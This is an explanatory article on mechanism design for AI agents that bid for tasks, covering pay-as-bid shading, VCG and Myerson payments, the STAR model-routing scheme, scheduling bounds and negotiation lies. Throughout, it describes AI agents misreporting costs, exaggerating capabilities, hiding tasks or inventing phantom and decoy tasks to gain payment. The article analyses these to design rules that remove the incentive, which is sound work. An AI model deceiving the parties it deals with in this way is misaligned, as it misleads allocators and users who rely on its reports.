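# Can AI agents that bid for tasks be kept truthful? Payments, learning and strategic misreporting in task assignment

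## Why would an AI agent misreport what a task is worth to it?

Task assignment means deciding which workers should do which jobs. If one person owns all the workers and knows what each job costs each of them, that person can calculate the best assignment. When the workers have different owners and only each worker knows its own costs, whoever assigns the jobs has to ask for those costs. The answers determine who gets the work and how much they are paid, so a worker may gain by misreporting its costs. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested participants with private information still reach a good joint result.

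*Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001) gave the computer-science branch of mechanism design its name. It starts from the fact that computers on the internet belong to different people and organisations, so a designer should expect each machine to act in its owner's interest rather than follow the protocol. Its examples are processors sharing spare capacity and routers forwarding messages. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence and now usually run on a language model, also have different owners and can be expected to act in their interests. Several groups propose letting these agents trade work with each other.

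Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect trade between AI agents to grow into an economic layer of its own, operating too fast for people to oversee directly. In one of their scenarios, a robot pays another for the time and energy to do a nearby job. In another, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation for their users, and the one that gives way is compensated in a virtual currency. An assistant in that position has a reason to overstate how much its user wanted the room. They also suggest giving every user the same budget of currency and letting the assistants bid for shared resources, with bids "ideally reflecting" how much each user wants them. Whether the bids reflect this depends on the rules of the auction.

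In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue for decentralised market hubs where one party advertises a task and agents bid against each other for it. Companies have begun to build similar markets. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX is opening one in which agents hire each other and settle the payments themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey of the area, says such a market must establish, among other things, whether an agent's claimed capability and price are credible.

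### Costs, reports and payments

The standard model has few parts. Each agent has a private cost for each task, a number that only the agent knows. For an AI agent the cost might consist of the tokens it processes, the fees it pays for other services and the energy it uses. Each agent sends a report of its costs to an allocator, which can be a person, a program or a protocol. The allocator picks the assignment with the lowest total reported cost and pays each agent an amount that depends on the reports. The agent's utility, the quantity it tries to make as large as possible, is

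utility = payment − true cost of the tasks it does.

An agent that gets no task and no payment has utility zero. Some papers use private values instead of costs. A private value is a cost with the sign reversed, so a task that costs an agent 5 is worth −5 to it before payment. In an auction, the agent's report is called a bid, and it can include more than a number. In *Diagon* (2026), a testbed for labour markets of AI agents, a bid consists of a price and a written proposal, and bidders cannot see each other's bids.

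Only a few companies make the strongest models, so an allocator could test them, but Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) give two reasons in *MarketBench* why testing may not replace asking the agents. First, a model's performance and token use on a particular task are hard to predict, even when everyone knows the model. Second, an agent also includes an execution environment, surrounding software and data from its operator, much of which an outsider cannot see. *MarketBench* also examines the value of this private knowledge in a simple setting where a buyer faces a strong, expensive agent and a weak, cheap one, and each agent knows whether it can solve the task. If the task is worth more than either agent's cost, giving it to the cheapest agent that can solve it never does worse than always using the same agent or running both at once. This result assumes that the agents bid on what they know.

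An AI agent can be paid in several ways. The simplest is money for the owner, who has set the agent up to earn it. Payment can also be credits that the agent spends on computing power or on other agents' help. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes experiments in which agents needed energy to keep operating and began, without any economic instructions, to exchange resources and negotiate over access to opportunities. In such a setting, credits serve much the same purpose as wages. Payment can also be part of a training reward, the score that a developer uses to adjust a model's behaviour, so that ways of bidding that earn more become more frequent. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which concerns the pay of one long-lived assistant rather than a market, includes the continuation of the agent's identity among the things its principal can offer.

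The theory assumes only that the agent acts to increase payment minus cost, whether or not it wants anything in a human sense. This is close to true by design for a bidding program optimised for profit, but for a language model that has only been instructed to bid, it is a guess that needs evidence. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero think that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda against their users, and expect this to change once agents act for many different people and firms whose objectives others cannot see. But an agent doesn't need a hidden agenda to misreport, because even one that is perfectly loyal to its owner has a motive to mislead an allocator that works for somebody else.

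### Three agents and two tasks

Suppose there are two tasks and three agents, and each agent can do at most one task. Their private costs are as follows.

| Agent | Cost of task 1 | Cost of task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 7 |

There are six ways to fill the two tasks. The cheapest gives task 1 to B and task 2 to A, for a total of 3 + 5 = 8. The next cheapest gives task 1 to A and task 2 to C, for 2 + 7 = 9. A is the cheapest agent for both tasks, but it gets task 2 because B can do task 1 for only 1 more than A.

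The most obvious payment rule is to pay each winner what it reported, which is called a pay-as-bid or first-price auction. If everyone is honest, A receives 5 for work that costs it 5, so its utility is zero. Suppose A instead reports 3 for task 1 and 6.99 for task 2. Assigning A to task 2 and B to task 1 now appears to cost 9.99, while every assignment without A on task 2 appears to cost at least 10. A therefore keeps the task, is paid 6.99, and is 1.99 better off than if it had been honest. If A had asked for more than 7, the allocator would have chosen C instead.

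Both numbers in the false report matter. If A had left its report for task 1 at 2, it could have raised its report for task 2 only to just under 6, because above that the allocator would have moved A to task 1 and given task 2 to C.

Shading means bidding away from one's true cost or value to get a better price. So far it has only moved money from the allocator to A, and the assignment is still the cheapest one. But B can shade too. If the others are honest, B could report almost 4 for task 1 and still win it. A profits by reporting (3, 6.9) if B is honest, and B profits by reporting (3.9, 9) if A is honest. If both do this, the efficient assignment appears to cost 10.8, so the allocator instead gives task 1 to A and task 2 to C, which appears to cost 10. The true cost of that assignment is 9, one more than necessary, and B gets no task. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic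 Markets* (2026) studies the equivalent loss when AI agents bid for users' prompts, where an agent that could create more value shades too much and loses to one that creates less.

Paying nothing would not help, because A would then report enormous costs for both tasks and stay idle. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* covers the same two naive rules for the sale of an item, where bidders pay rather than get paid. If the item is free, everyone exaggerates how much they value it, and if the winner pays its own bid, everyone bids low.

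### What "truthful" means

A mechanism is a rule for assigning tasks together with a rule for paying agents. It is truthful if an honest report is best for every agent whatever the others report. Spelled out: take any agent, any true costs, any false report it might send and any combination of reports from the others. Then

utility from the honest report ≥ utility from the false report.

Economists call this property dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. It is a strong requirement because it must hold even when the other agents lie, make mistakes or act at random. The inequality allows ties, so some lies may leave an agent no worse off than telling the truth.

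Under some payment rules, called truthful mechanisms, an agent gains nothing by misreporting. Suppose only task 1 is on offer, the lowest bidder gets it, and the allocator pays the winner the second-lowest bid. A wins by bidding its true cost of 2 and is paid B's bid of 3. A cannot raise that payment, because its own bid decides only whether it wins, and if it bid above 3 it would lose the task and the profit of 1. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments extend the idea to several tasks at once. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* notes that recent work on markets of AI agents has largely favoured rules of this kind.

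The misreport gain measures how far a mechanism falls short. It is the most an agent could gain by replacing its honest report with another, and in a truthful mechanism it is zero. In the pay-as-bid example, with the other agents honest, the gain is 2 for A, 1 for B and nothing for C, which could win a task only by bidding below its own cost. (Strictly, A and B can get as close to these figures as they like without reaching them, unless ties go their way.)

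Individual rationality, a separate requirement, means that an honest agent never loses by taking part. A rule can meet this requirement and still reward lying. Under pay-as-bid, for example, an honest winner breaks even but could profit by misreporting.

Truthfulness also has a weaker, Bayesian form, in which agents know the probability distribution of everyone's costs or values. Honesty then has to be best only on average, and only if the others are honest too. In Nisan's example, Alice and Bob bid for an item in a first-price auction, and each has a private value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Suppose Bob always bids half his value. If Alice's value is a and she bids x, with x no more than ½, she wins with probability 2x and then earns a − x. Her average profit is 2x(a − x), which is largest at x = a/2. So she should also bid half her value, and the two strategies are best replies to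 each other.

Nobody is honest in that auction, but a designer can turn it into one where people are. The revelation principle states that if any set of rules produces a certain outcome when all agents play their best strategies, another mechanism produces the same outcome with agents reporting the truth. The new mechanism collects the reports and plays each agent's old strategy on its behalf, so an agent that lied would only make the mechanism play worse for it.

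For Alice and Bob, this means a program that asks for their values, halves them and enters the results as bids. Honesty is then best on average, but not always. If Alice's value is 0.8 and Bob reports 0.2, Alice pays 0.4 by being honest, when a report of 0.21 would have won the item for about a quarter of that. A bidder who can guess the other's report still has a reason to lie, so the stronger definition is more attractive when nobody knows much about the other agents. The principle still narrows the search, because if no truthful mechanism achieves some result, no other bidding protocol can achieve it in dominant strategies.

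### Learning, lies and mistakes

Authors in this field attach the word "learned" to quite different things, and a result about one of them need not hold for another.

Some bidders are algorithms that learn over many rounds by adjusting their bids according to what they earn. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) benchmarks four of them, including the reinforcement-learning method PPO, on how well they find profitable prices and degrees of shading.

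A language model that bids from a prompt reads the rules and its private value, then answers with a number. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) uses auctions with three bidders whose values are drawn at random from the whole numbers 0 to 49. The model may never have taken part in an auction before, so anything else it knows about bidding comes from its training, which may well include advice written for auctions with other rules.

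In other systems, the allocator, which assigns the work, learns from data. In *IEMAS* (2026), a scheme for routing requests to language-model agents, the platform uses a model to predict quantities such as each agent's cost, speed and performance, and runs its auction on those predictions. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) does not assume that the companies providing the models know what a given user's task will cost them. The allocator has to learn this from experience, and the providers may have reasons to influence what it learns.

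An agent that does not know its own costs can misreport them without lying, because a lie is a report that differs from the agent's own best estimate, and that estimate may be wrong. Suppose A believes that task 2 would cost it 7.5, when the true cost is 5, and so reports (2, 7.5). The allocator gives task 1 to A and task 2 to C, at a true cost of 9. This wastes as much as when A and B both shaded their bids, but a truthful mechanism does not prevent it, since A already reported its best estimate.

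Errors of this kind are common. Fradkin and Krishnan asked six models that were recent in April 2026 to estimate their chances of completing each of 93 software tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's estimates averaged 92.9% and GPT-5.2's averaged 63.2%, but each model completed 80.6% of the tasks. The request offered no reward for overstating or understating these chances, so poor self-knowledge is the natural explanation.

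In other cases, it is harder to tell why an agent misreported. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had language models rank the partners they preferred, and a fixed procedure then paired them up. Under the Boston mechanism, models that submitted false rankings tended to get better partners, which looks like competent strategy. Under a more intricate procedure called EADA, false rankings often left them worse off. The results don't establish whether those models misunderstood the rules or lied strategically and miscalculated. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero see the same difficulty in work that agents pass to one another, where an outsider often cannot tell incompetence from malice. They propose strict auditing of both successful and failed jobs.

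## How do VCG payments make honesty the best policy?

A profited from lying in the pay-as-bid auction because its report affected both which task it got and how much the allocator paid it for that task. In a second-price auction for a single task, an agent's report affects whether it wins, but not how much it is paid if it wins. VCG payments extend this to any number of tasks. They are named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who published the parts between 1961 and 1973.

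### The payment rule and its proof

The allocator collects the reports and picks the assignment with the lowest total reported cost, as before. Then, for each agent, it works out what the tasks would have cost if that agent had not been there. The payment to agent i is

payment to i = (least total cost without i) − (the other agents' cost in the chosen assignment),

where every cost comes from the reports. In the running example, the chosen assignment gives task 1 to B and task 2 to A. Without A, the cheapest option would be B on task 1 and C on task 2, for 3 + 7 = 10. The only other agent at work in the chosen assignment is B, at a cost of 3, so A receives 10 − 3 = 7. The same sum for the others gives the following.

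| Agent | Least cost without it | Others' cost in the chosen assignment | Payment | Own cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The allocator pays 11 in total for work that costs 8.

The proof that honesty is best takes only a few lines. Suppose A sends some report, true or false, and the allocator responds with an assignment x. A's profit is its payment minus its true cost:

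profit = (least cost without A) − (others' reported cost in x) − (A's true cost in x).

A's report has no effect on the first term, so A can treat it as a constant. The other two terms add up to the total cost of x, with A counted at its true cost. So

profit = constant − total cost of x.

A therefore does best under the assignment with the lowest total cost, which the allocator picks if A reports its true costs. A lie can lead the allocator to an assignment with a higher total cost, but never a lower one. This holds even if other agents lie. A false report from B changes both the constant and the total, but A's best reply is still the truth. The payments are also individually rational, meaning that an honest A never loses by taking part. The allocator could always have left A idle, so the total cost of x is never above the constant.

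A's profitable lie under pay-as-bid, a report of (3, 6.99), earns nothing extra under VCG, because the assignment and the payment of 7 stay the same. Other lies lower A's profit. If A reports (2, 6.5), the allocator gives task 1 to A and task 2 to C, because the total cost of that assignment appears to be 9, compared with 9.5 for the original one. A then receives 10 − 7 = 3 for a task that costs it 2, a profit of 1 instead of the 2 it would have made by reporting honestly. C can win task 2 by underbidding, with a reported cost of 5.9, but it then loses money because it receives 8 − 2 = 6 for work that costs it 7.

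The profits of 2, 1 and 0 equal the misreport gains under pay-as-bid because VCG gives each agent the most it could gain there by shading its bid if the others are honest. That amount is the gap between the least cost without the agent and the least cost with it.

The constant could be any other amount that does not depend on the agent's own report. *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State* (2012) describes the basic Groves scheme, which pays each agent whatever the others gain and deducts nothing. With costs, this would mean charging A the 3 that B spends. A's profit would be −8, the negative of the total cost of the work, so A would still want that total as low as possible but would rather not take part. Clarke's version fixes this by adding back the least the work would cost without the agent.

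*Paying for Space* (2026), which uses VCG to stop moving robots from colliding, states two of the proof's conditions: the allocator must find the exact minimum, and the set of permitted assignments must not depend on what the agents report. If the allocator only gets near the minimum, an agent may profit from a lie that steers the allocator closer to it. *Harnessing Individual Motivation for Collective Efficiency* (2026) adds that the work must still be possible if any one participant is removed. It also notes that VCG requires one optimisation for the assignment and another for each of the N participants. With three agents, that is four small problems, but with thousands of agents and tasks that interact, the computation can be a serious burden.

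*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, reports that only mechanisms in the VCG family are both truthful and efficient, meaning here that they choose the cheapest assignment, when the agents' possible preferences are varied enough. The survey also gives a theorem of Roberts that covers goals other than efficiency. If there are at least three possible outcomes and agents may value them in any way, a truthful rule has to maximise a weighted sum of the agents' values, plus perhaps a fixed bonus for some outcomes. Other truthful rules become possible when each agent has less private information.

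### Agents with one private number

A, B and C each have two private numbers, one per task. Often a single number is enough. A company that runs a language model might have a private cost per unit of computing, while everyone can see how many units each job needs. Let b be the unit cost that such an agent reports, and let q(b) be the amount of work the allocator gives it at that report, with the other agents' reports held fixed. Let d be the highest cost anyone may report. Honesty is then best under two conditions. First, q(b) must never rise as b rises. Second, the payment must be

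payment = b·q(b) + ∫ q(z) dz, with the integral running from b to d.

The allocator may add an amount that does not depend on b. Roger Myerson derived this rule for auctions in 1981, and Archer and Tardos applied it to computer scheduling in 2001.

Payments can't make agents honest unless the first condition holds. Suppose an allocator gave 5 units of work to an agent that reported a cost of 2 per unit and 8 units to one that reported 3. An agent with a true cost of 3 would be honest only if the three extra units brought at least 9 in extra pay. An agent with a true cost of 2 would be honest only if they brought no more than 6, since otherwise it would gain by claiming a cost of 3. The extra pay can't be both at least 9 and at most 6, so at least one of these agents would gain by lying.

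Suppose an agent gets 10 units of work if it reports a cost per unit below 2, four units if it reports between 2 and 5, and none above 5. Its true cost is 1 per unit. If it reports 1, the first part of the formula gives 10 and the integral gives 10 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 22, so it is paid 32 and makes a profit of 22. This payment equals 5 for each of the four units it would keep at any report up to 5, plus 2 for each of the six it would lose at a report of 2. If it reports 3 instead, it is still paid 5 for each of the four units, but it loses the other six, which would have earned a profit of 1 each, so its total profit drops to 16.

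With one indivisible task, the VCG payment is the same as in a second-price auction. A wins task 1 with any report below 3, and the formula pays A 2 + 1 = 3, which is B's bid.

### STAR: routing a workflow among model providers

*Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the one-number rule to a problem that seems too complex for it. A user has a workflow of many steps, each of which needs a language model, and several independent providers could do each step. Only the provider knows its own cost, which depends on its hardware, its electricity price and how busy it is. The steps also affect one another's costs. A coding assistant might plan with an expensive model, hand a routine edit to a cheap one and return to the expensive model to check the result. After each switch, the next model has to read the accumulated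 context again, which can cost more than the cheap edit saved.

The mechanism, STAR, puts these interactions into a public measure of workload:

workload of provider i = output tokens of its steps + ρ × input tokens of its steps.

The factor ρ converts input into output-sized units. If the provider also did the step that produced an input, it can reuse stored work, and that input adds only a fraction κ of its usual workload. In the reference set-up, ρ is 1/3 and κ is 0.1, so a context of 300,000 tokens adds 100,000 units for a new provider and 10,000 for one that already holds it. A provider's total cost is its private unit cost times this workload. The allocator converts each reported unit cost b into a score s(b) that never falls as b rises, then chooses the assignment with the smallest sum of score times workload.

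A change in one report may move many steps at once and alter everybody's workload, so it is not obvious that a provider with a higher report never gets more work. The proof compares two assignments. Let X be the best assignment when the provider reports a low cost z, and Y the best when it reports a higher cost z′. Write q for the provider's workload and R for everyone else's scored workload. Because each assignment is optimal at its own report,

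s(z)q(X) + R(X) ≤ s(z)q(Y) + R(Y)

s(z′)q(Y) + R(Y) ≤ s(z′)q(X) + R(X).

Adding the two lines cancels every R and leaves

[s(z′) − s(z)] × [q(Y) − q(X)] ≤ 0.

So if the score went up, the workload did not increase. If the score stayed the same, a fixed tie-breaking order returns the same assignment. The argument doesn't depend on how the workflow produces q, so it holds for any pattern of dependencies. The integral payment then makes honesty a dominant strategy and covers every honest provider's costs.

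If the score is the reported cost itself, the allocator picks the cheapest assignment, and the payments equal VCG payments whenever the provider could be left out and would get no work at its highest permitted report. STAR uses a different score because its aim is to spend as little of the user's money as possible. The score is Myerson's virtual cost,

φ(c) = c + F(c)/f(c),

where F(c) is the probability that the provider's cost is below c and f(c) is the probability density at c. The extra term reflects a side effect of the payment integral. If a provider would get work at cost c, the allocator has to pay it more whenever its cost turns out lower than c, and F/f weighs that expense.

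Suppose provider D's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and E's anything from 4 to 10. For a uniform distribution with lower end a, the virtual cost is 2c − a. If D's cost is 5 and E's is 6, their virtual costs are 10 and 8, so E gets the job even though its cost is higher. E receives 7, the highest report at which it would still win. A plain second-price auction would have hired D for 6, so the user pays 1 more. But if D's cost had been 3, D would have won and received 4, where the plain auction would again have paid 6. Averaged over all possible costs, the savings are larger than the losses. Liu and colleagues prove that no deterministic truthful mechanism that covers providers' costs has a lower expected payment, provided that the costs are independent, the allocator knows their distributions and virtual costs never fall as costs rise.

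How much this saves depends on how different the providers are. In simulations on 24 workflow designs, when every provider's cost was uniformly distributed within its range, STAR paid 1.5% to 3.3% less than the version that scores providers by their reported costs, and the saving was statistically clear in only 2 designs. When the distributions had strongly different shapes, STAR cut payments by 22% to 31% in all 24. In one such test, the average payment fell from 2.53 to 1.84 even though the cost of the work rose from 1.26 to 1.45, so the whole saving came out of the providers' profits. In the varied market, errors of up to about 22% in estimating the distributions' shapes barely reduced a saving of about 30%. Such errors cannot make lying profitable, because any score that never falls as the reported cost rises keeps the mechanism truthful.

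Accounting for context has a separate benefit. Planning the whole workflow was compared with picking the cheapest provider for each step in isolation. It cut the cost of the work by 2% when each step passed on as many tokens as the next one generated, and by 67% when it passed on sixteen times as many. It saved nothing when there was no discount for reused context.

These providers are simulated, with cost distributions chosen for the study, and nobody has shown that real providers differ as much as the favourable cases assume. The truthfulness result does not depend on how much providers differ, but it does require an exact optimum and public workloads. The second requirement is harder to meet because, as Fradkin and Krishnan pointed out, token use on a given task is hard to predict. The proof covers only misreports of unit cost, so it does not apply if a provider can also exaggerate its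 token count or its competence.

### What truthful payments cost

In the running example, the allocator pays 11 for work that costs 8. The excess can be far larger. Suppose a job has ten steps, and ten specialists would do one step each at a cost of 1, while a single generalist would do the whole job for 20. Under VCG, the allocator hires the specialists. If any one of them were missing, the generalist would do the whole job instead, so each specialist receives 20 − 9 = 11. The allocator therefore pays 110 in total, compared with the generalist's cost of 20.

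*Beyond VCG* studies this problem of hiring a team and uses "frugality" to mean how little a mechanism overpays. It also describes the extreme case, where one agent is part of every possible solution and can demand any price. If C left the running example, both A and B would be in that position, and the VCG payment would be undefined. STAR avoids this only because it has a public ceiling on unit costs, which sets the pay of a provider with no rival.

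Pay-as-bid may not be cheaper, because agents shade their bids. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compares first-price and second-price auctions for a sale like the one to Alice and Bob, and the seller earns 1/3 on average in both. At least in this simple case, the buyer or seller pays for the agents' private information under either rule, and the truthful rule only makes that expense visible.

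When agents trade with each other, VCG can pay sellers more than it collects from buyers, and someone has to cover the difference. Suppose one agent can do a task at a cost of 4 and another values the result at 6. VCG charges the buyer 4 and pays the seller 6, which leaves a shortfall of 2. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if the ranges of possible costs and values overlap, no mechanism can make every worthwhile trade happen, balance its budget, leave no one worse off and keep honesty the best policy all at once. This is true even if honesty has to be best only on average. A marketplace where AI agents hire one another must therefore give up one of these properties, for example by using outside money to cover the shortfall.

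### Finishing early

VCG minimises total cost, but people who assign computing jobs often care about when the last machine finishes. Suppose ten jobs must be divided among ten machines, and each job takes 1 hour on the first machine and 1.1 hours on any other. VCG gives all ten jobs to the first machine, which needs 10 hours, although giving each machine one job would finish everything in 1.1 hours. *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026) uses a similar example to show that with n machines VCG can take nearly n times as long as necessary.

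Truthfulness restricts how jobs can be assigned, whatever the payments. Take two machines and four jobs that last an hour on either, and suppose a truthful rule gives each machine two jobs. Now suppose machine 1 becomes almost instantaneous at its two jobs and very slightly slower at the other two. The rule must still give machine 1 the same two jobs. Otherwise, machine 1 would gain either by reporting its old times after the change or by reporting the new times before it. So machine 2 works for two hours while machine 1 is nearly idle, even though moving one job from machine 2 to machine 1 would finish everything in about one hour.

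Nisan and Ronen used similar reasoning to prove that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a finishing time less than twice the best possible. They conjectured that the true factor was n, which would mean that no such mechanism could beat VCG in the worst case. Over two decades, other researchers raised the proven factor from 2 to 3, and then to one that grows with the square root of n. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2023) then showed that it is n, even if the mechanism has unlimited computing time.

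Randomness improves the worst-case ratio by about a factor of two. In *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling*, Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues (2026) proved that a mechanism which tosses coins, and makes honesty best on average over the tosses, still has a worst-case ratio of at least (n + 1)/2 for n machines. Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026) reached the same bound with a different proof in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*, and Li found a mechanism that attains it exactly for seven or more machines. In the bad case, every job takes one hour. A central machine must do one job itself, and each of the n − 1 other jobs can go either to it or to a different neighbour. Both machines would take equally long on a shared job, so a fair rule that considers each job alone gives it to the central machine half the time. That machine's expected work is then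 1 + (n − 1)/2 hours, although all the machines could have finished in one hour if the neighbours had taken the shared jobs. The hard part of the proofs is to show that a truthful mechanism cannot do better by considering all the jobs together.

There are two ways around the result. The first applies when machines differ only in their overall speed, so that each has one private number. Wang and colleagues credit Archer and Tardos with showing that a truthful mechanism can then achieve the best finishing time, given enough computing power. The second is for the allocator to verify what happened after the jobs are done. Nisan and Ronen found an optimal mechanism for that case, though it needs exponential computing time. An allocator that logs how long AI agents take may be closer to this case than to the one in the conjecture.

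### Truthful rules without payments

Some allocators cannot pay at all. *Optimization of Payments in Dominant Strategy* notes that if agents may have any preferences, the only truthful rules without money are dictatorial, meaning that one agent's preferences decide the outcome. Task assignment allows other truthful rules because an agent usually cares only about its own task. One is serial dictatorship, in which agents choose in a fixed order from the remaining tasks. It is truthful because the allocator uses an agent's report only to pick that agent's favourite among the tasks left.

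The rule can also be wasteful. Suppose A, B and C belong to one organisation that obliges the first two agents in the order to take one task each, without pay. If A goes first and B second, A takes task 1 at a cost of 2 and B has to do task 2 at a cost of 9. The total is 11, while the cheapest assignment costs 8. B would pay A 4 to swap and A would accept, but the rule doesn't account for how strongly each agent prefers one task to the other. If C goes first and B second, the total is 15. The average over all six possible orders is 10.67, and only one order, B and then A, produces the cheapest assignment.

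### Difference rewards in multi-agent learning

Researchers who train teams of cooperating agents arrived at something very like VCG by a different route. In reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its behaviour to increase a reward. The simplest way to train a team is to give every member the team's total result as its reward. This corresponds to the basic Groves scheme, in which each agent's profit rises and falls with the total. Every agent then gains by improving the team's result, but the reward is hard to learn from because one agent's contribution is hard to separate from the effects of everyone else's actions.

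*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) sets out the general problem of choosing private rewards that lead a group to a good joint result. This work led to a solution called the difference reward, which is the team's result minus what that result would have been without the agent. The subtracted part does not depend on what the agent does, so the agent can raise its reward only by raising the team's result. VCG is truthful for the same reason. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* explains the practical benefit as a better signal-to-noise ratio than a shared team reward provides.

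Garrido-Merchán calls the VCG payment and the difference reward the same formula, which is slightly too strong. Suppose each finished task in the running example is worth 10 to the team, so the team's result is 20 − 8 = 12. The usual difference reward removes A and leaves everyone else in place, as *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) specifies for an early version. Task 2 then goes undone, the result is 10 − 3 = 7, and A's reward is 12 − 7 = 5. VCG lets the others reorganise, so C takes over task 2, the result is 20 − 10 = 10, and A's profit is 12 − 10 = 2. Both amounts give A the right incentive, but only the VCG profit reflects how easily the team could replace A.

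The difference reward takes less computation because it needs no new optimisation. A team in training also has no budget to protect, so the rewards don't have to add up to a particular total. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, three agents together produce 14, but their difference rewards sum to 15 because each agent gets full credit for gains that also required the others.

Wolpert and Tumer observed that a designer who sets the agents' goals does not need auctions or other ways to elicit honesty. That holds for a fleet with a single owner. But if A's owner built it to earn money, the allocator can change what it pays A but not A's goal.

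## What does market-based bidding do to the incentive to misreport?

Computers were bidding for tasks long before there was reason to doubt their bids. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a network of processors that divide up a problem none of them can solve alone. A processor with a task to hand out becomes the task's manager and sends the others an announcement briefly describing the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline. Idle processors rank the announcements they receive and bid for the task that suits them best. The manager compares the bids and awards a contract, and the winner may split the task and hand out the parts in the same way.

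Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some processors can analyse signals but have no sensors, so they act as managers and announce that they need signal data. Each sensor node bids to the nearest manager it has heard from, listing its position and sensors. The manager picks a set of nodes that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors. The bids contain no prices and nobody earns anything. Since all the nodes serve the same map, none gains by claiming a sensor it lacks. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) places the Contract Net among centrally directed systems.

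Roboticists took up the same cycle of announcement, bid and award around 2000. In Gerkey and Matarić's MURDOCH system of 2002, a robot's bid was a score for how well it suited the task. In later systems, robots bid the distance that a new task would add to their route. These robots also worked for a single team, so a bid was just an estimate. If the bidders belong to different firms, the protocol gives the work, and any money that comes with it, to whoever sends the most attractive bid, and does nothing to discourage exaggeration.

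### Hiding letters and inventing them

In *Consenting Agents*, the text of a 1993 lecture, Rosenschein and Zlotkin drop the assumption of a single designer. They imagine telephone companies' computers bidding for each call as a customer dials, and they favour a second-price rule because it gives no company a reason to spend money on modelling its rivals' costs. Most of the lecture concerns agents that trade work instead of money. Each agent starts with a list of tasks it must do, and the agents may redistribute them to save effort. An agent's gain from a deal is the cost of its original tasks minus the cost of the tasks it ends up with. The two agents settle on the deal with the largest product of their gains.

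Here an agent reports its list of tasks, and it can lie by leaving some out. Two postmen, P and Q, serve a circular road 8 km long. P has a letter for a house 1 km from the post office and another for a house 3 km away in the other direction. Q has one letter, for the house directly opposite the post office. Alone, each would walk 8 km. Since one lap delivers everything, honest postmen toss a coin for it and walk 4 km each on average. Now suppose P hides the letter for the near house. P's declared work takes only 6 km, so P can't be expected to agree to an 8 km lap. The only deal left is for Q to take both declared letters, which adds nothing to Q's walk. P then secretly delivers the hidden letter and walks 2 km.

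This lie no longer benefits P if the postmen can use a weighted coin to decide who does all the work. With declared costs of 6 and 8, the product of the gains is largest if P walks the lap with probability 3/8. P then has a 3/8 chance of walking 8 km and a 5/8 chance of walking 2 km to deliver the hidden letter. It walks 4.25 km on average, slightly more than if it had been honest.

Agents can also invent tasks. Suppose both postmen have letters for a near house, a round trip of 2 km, and for a far house in the opposite direction, a round trip of 6 km. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who gets the near house. If P claims to have another letter for a house well beyond the near one, a round trip of 8 km, the best deal sends P to the near side and Q to the far house. P then walks only 2 km, because the extra letter doesn't exist. Rosenschein and Zlotkin call the invented letter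 a phantom letter. A decoy is an invented task that the agent can produce if challenged, for example by writing the letter on the spot, so it is safer for the agent than a phantom.

Whether such lies benefit an agent depends on how task costs combine. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that no lie helps if a weighted lottery picks one agent to do all the work and costs are "concave", meaning that an extra task never adds more cost for an agent that already has more to do. Under a weaker condition, that doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately, decoys often help, even if the agent doesn't know the other's full list. *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains* extends the analysis to larger groups, which share the work according to the average extra cost that each agent's tasks cause. Hiding tasks then never helps under the weaker condition. Phantom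 tasks can be discovered, so a large enough fine deters them, but decoys can still help unless costs are concave.

### One auction after another

A market that sells tasks one at a time can reward misreporting, even with money and second prices. Suppose the allocator in the running example holds a second-price auction for task 1 and then another for task 2 among the two agents still free. The table compares an honest first bid by A with a bid of 4, assuming everyone else is honest.

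| | A bids 2 for task 1 | A bids 4 for task 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | A wins and receives 3 | B wins and receives 4 |
| Task 2 | C wins and receives 9 | A wins and receives 7 |
| A's profit | 1 | 2 |
| True cost of the work | 9 | 8 |
| Allocator pays | 12 | 11 |

Each auction is truthful by itself, but A can do only one task. If it wins task 1, it gives up a profit of 2 on task 2. A bid of 4 on task 1 therefore equals A's full cost, which is the 2 it spends on the task plus the 2 in lost profit. In this case the misreport also helps the allocator, because the work goes to the cheapest agents and the payments equal the VCG payments.

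The drawback is that A has to guess C's cost for task 2, which it wouldn't need to do in a truthful mechanism. If that cost were 5.5 instead of 7, A would earn only 0.5 on task 2 and would have done better to win task 1. The order of the auctions also matters. If task 2 comes first, honest bids lead to the cheapest assignment, though the allocator pays 13. The allocator can't reliably choose the better order without knowing the costs it is trying to find out.

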